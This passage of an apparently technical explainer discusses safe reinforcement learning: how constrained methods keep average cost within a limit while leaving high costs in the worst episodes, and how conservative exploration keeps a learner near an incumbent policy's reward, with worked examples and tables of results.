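Both guarantees apply to the expected cost, which is an average over episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a limit of 25. A policy has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100, four times the limit, in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within the limit.

They therefore measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. They trained five standard constrained methods for a million steps, the stretch of training that matters here, and ran each final policy for 100 test episodes. These are the results for a task where a simulated robot steers to a series of goals among hazards:

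| Method | Return | Average cost | Average cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC with Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO kept its average cost within the limit, but it earned about a ninth of the best return, and its worst episodes had costs more than five times the limit. Across this task and two harder ones, the worst tenth of episodes had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. After a million steps, most of these methods had not yet reached the average safety they aim for, let alone protection against bad episodes.

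Stricter penalties did not fix this. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger constraints in 38 training runs, and the return fell to almost nothing before the worst episodes came within the limit. On tasks where simulated bodies run under a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within the limit and kept a good return, perhaps because a runner can slow down a little, whereas the robot has to pass hazards to reach its goals. That explanation is uncertain because the two groups of tasks differ in many other ways.

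All of these tests used frozen copies of the final policies, so the costs during training may have been higher.

### Conservative exploration

An owner may have no list of safety limits but know exactly how well the incumbent policy performs. Conservative exploration uses that performance as the standard. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require that at every point in learning

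learner's total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the incumbent would have earned

With α = 0.1, the learner must keep at least 90 percent of the incumbent's total. It builds up a surplus by running the incumbent, then uses that surplus to explore.

Suppose the incumbent earns 10 points an episode and the rule requires a running total of at least 90% of that, or 9 points per episode. Each incumbent episode then adds 1 point to the surplus, and an exploratory episode that earns nothing uses up 9. After 100 incumbent episodes the surplus is 100 points, enough for 11 such failures. A twelfth would raise the required total to 1,008 points, but the learner would have only 1,000.

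| Share the learner must keep | Surplus from an incumbent episode | Cost of an episode that earns nothing | Such episodes per 100 incumbent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 25 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Before each episode, or each stretch of steps in a system that never restarts, the learner proposes a new policy. It then makes a deliberately low estimate of the total reward from that policy and all earlier exploratory ones. If the total satisfies the rule, it runs the new policy; otherwise it runs the incumbent. It learns from the data in both cases.

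The low estimates are necessary because nobody knows how good an untried policy is, but they also delay good policies. If a new policy would earn 10.5 points an episode but the evidence so far supports only 4, the rule deducts 5 points for each episode of it, so 100 episodes of the incumbent allow only 20 of the new policy.

On a real system, switching back to the old controller may not restore the surplus immediately. If an exploratory policy lets an office block overheat during the night, the old controller starts the morning in a worse position than if it had run all night. Garcelon and colleagues therefore argue that a learner should be more careful in such systems than in problems where each choice has no effect on later ones.

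### Why an agent can't promise never to fall below the incumbent

The bottom row of the table shows one reason. A learner that must keep 100 percent never builds a surplus, so it can try a new policy only if it already knows the policy is at least as good as the incumbent. Without prior knowledge, it has to run the incumbent forever.

The other reason is luck. Suppose the best possible policy earns an average of 10.5 points an episode and the incumbent earns 10, each with an episode-to-episode standard deviation of 5. After 100 episodes the best policy should be 50 points ahead, but the gap between the two totals has a standard deviation of about 71, so the best policy would be behind about 24 percent of the time. Garcelon and colleagues point out that for this reason no algorithm can guarantee that its actual rewards will always reach even a fixed share of the incumbent's. Their guarantee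 covers expected rewards and holds with high probability.

The rule also covers the running total, so a learner with a large surplus can have a very bad episode. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, apply the rule to every episode separately, so the learner can't save up a surplus. At each step, their algorithm, StepMix, follows the new policy with some probability and the incumbent otherwise, and it raises that probability as the evidence improves. For example, an episode might have a single decision, for which the incumbent earns 10 and the new policy might earn 0. If the learner's expected reward must be at least 90 percent of the incumbent's, StepMix can follow the new policy with a probability of 10 percent. Every episode then has an expected reward of at least 9, but one in ten may still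 earn nothing.

### How much the rule slows learning

If the learner must keep 90 percent of the incumbent policy's score and its exploratory episodes score nothing, it needs 9,000 incumbent episodes to offset 1,000 exploratory ones, so exploring takes ten times as long. The delay shrinks as the new policies improve. If the incumbent scores 10 points per episode, an exploratory episode that scores 8 uses only 1 point of the surplus above the 90 percent minimum, and one that scores more than 9 adds to the surplus.

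Garcelon and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small stock-control problem, in which a manager decides each month how many items to order. The incumbent policy earned a reward of 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. At first the algorithm ran the incumbent, so it lost reward relative to the best policy at the same rate. It then mixed in exploration, and eventually behaved like UCRL2, the unrestricted algorithm it builds on. The first phase lasted longer when the algorithm had to keep a larger share of the incumbent's reward. UCRL2 learned faster but fell below the required share for a significant part of the first 15,000 steps, while the conservative algorithm never did.

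In theory the slowdown fades, and the conservative algorithm's regret grows at the same rate as UCRL2's over a long enough run. Like the regret bound for UCB-VI, this result is of little use for predicting early training, because even here the proven limit on the time spent running the incumbent is millions of steps. The guarantee of keeping most of the incumbent's reward, however, holds from the first step.

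*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) adapted the rule to deep networks. An ordinary learning agent proposes policies, and separate networks estimate from past data how well each would do. On a pole-balancing task, ordinary DQN broke the rule badly at the start of training. The conservative version stayed close to the incumbent and still reached the maximum score with little delay. On two simulated running tasks, the conservative agent kept to the rule most of the time, but only after the team tightened the rule to compensate for networks that overestimate rewards. The incumbents were half-trained agents that supplied useful data, which may have helped the conservative agents learn faster. Each test had only three runs, and without a proof that the networks' estimates are low enough, the method can't guarantee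 that an agent will keep to the rule.

Like a regret bound, the rule limits the total reward lost but not the size of any one failure. A surplus of 100 points allows 11 episodes that earn nothing or one that earns −91. If the 11 episodes are days of wasted electricity and the one is a wrecked compressor, the owner also needs a separate limit on constraint cost.
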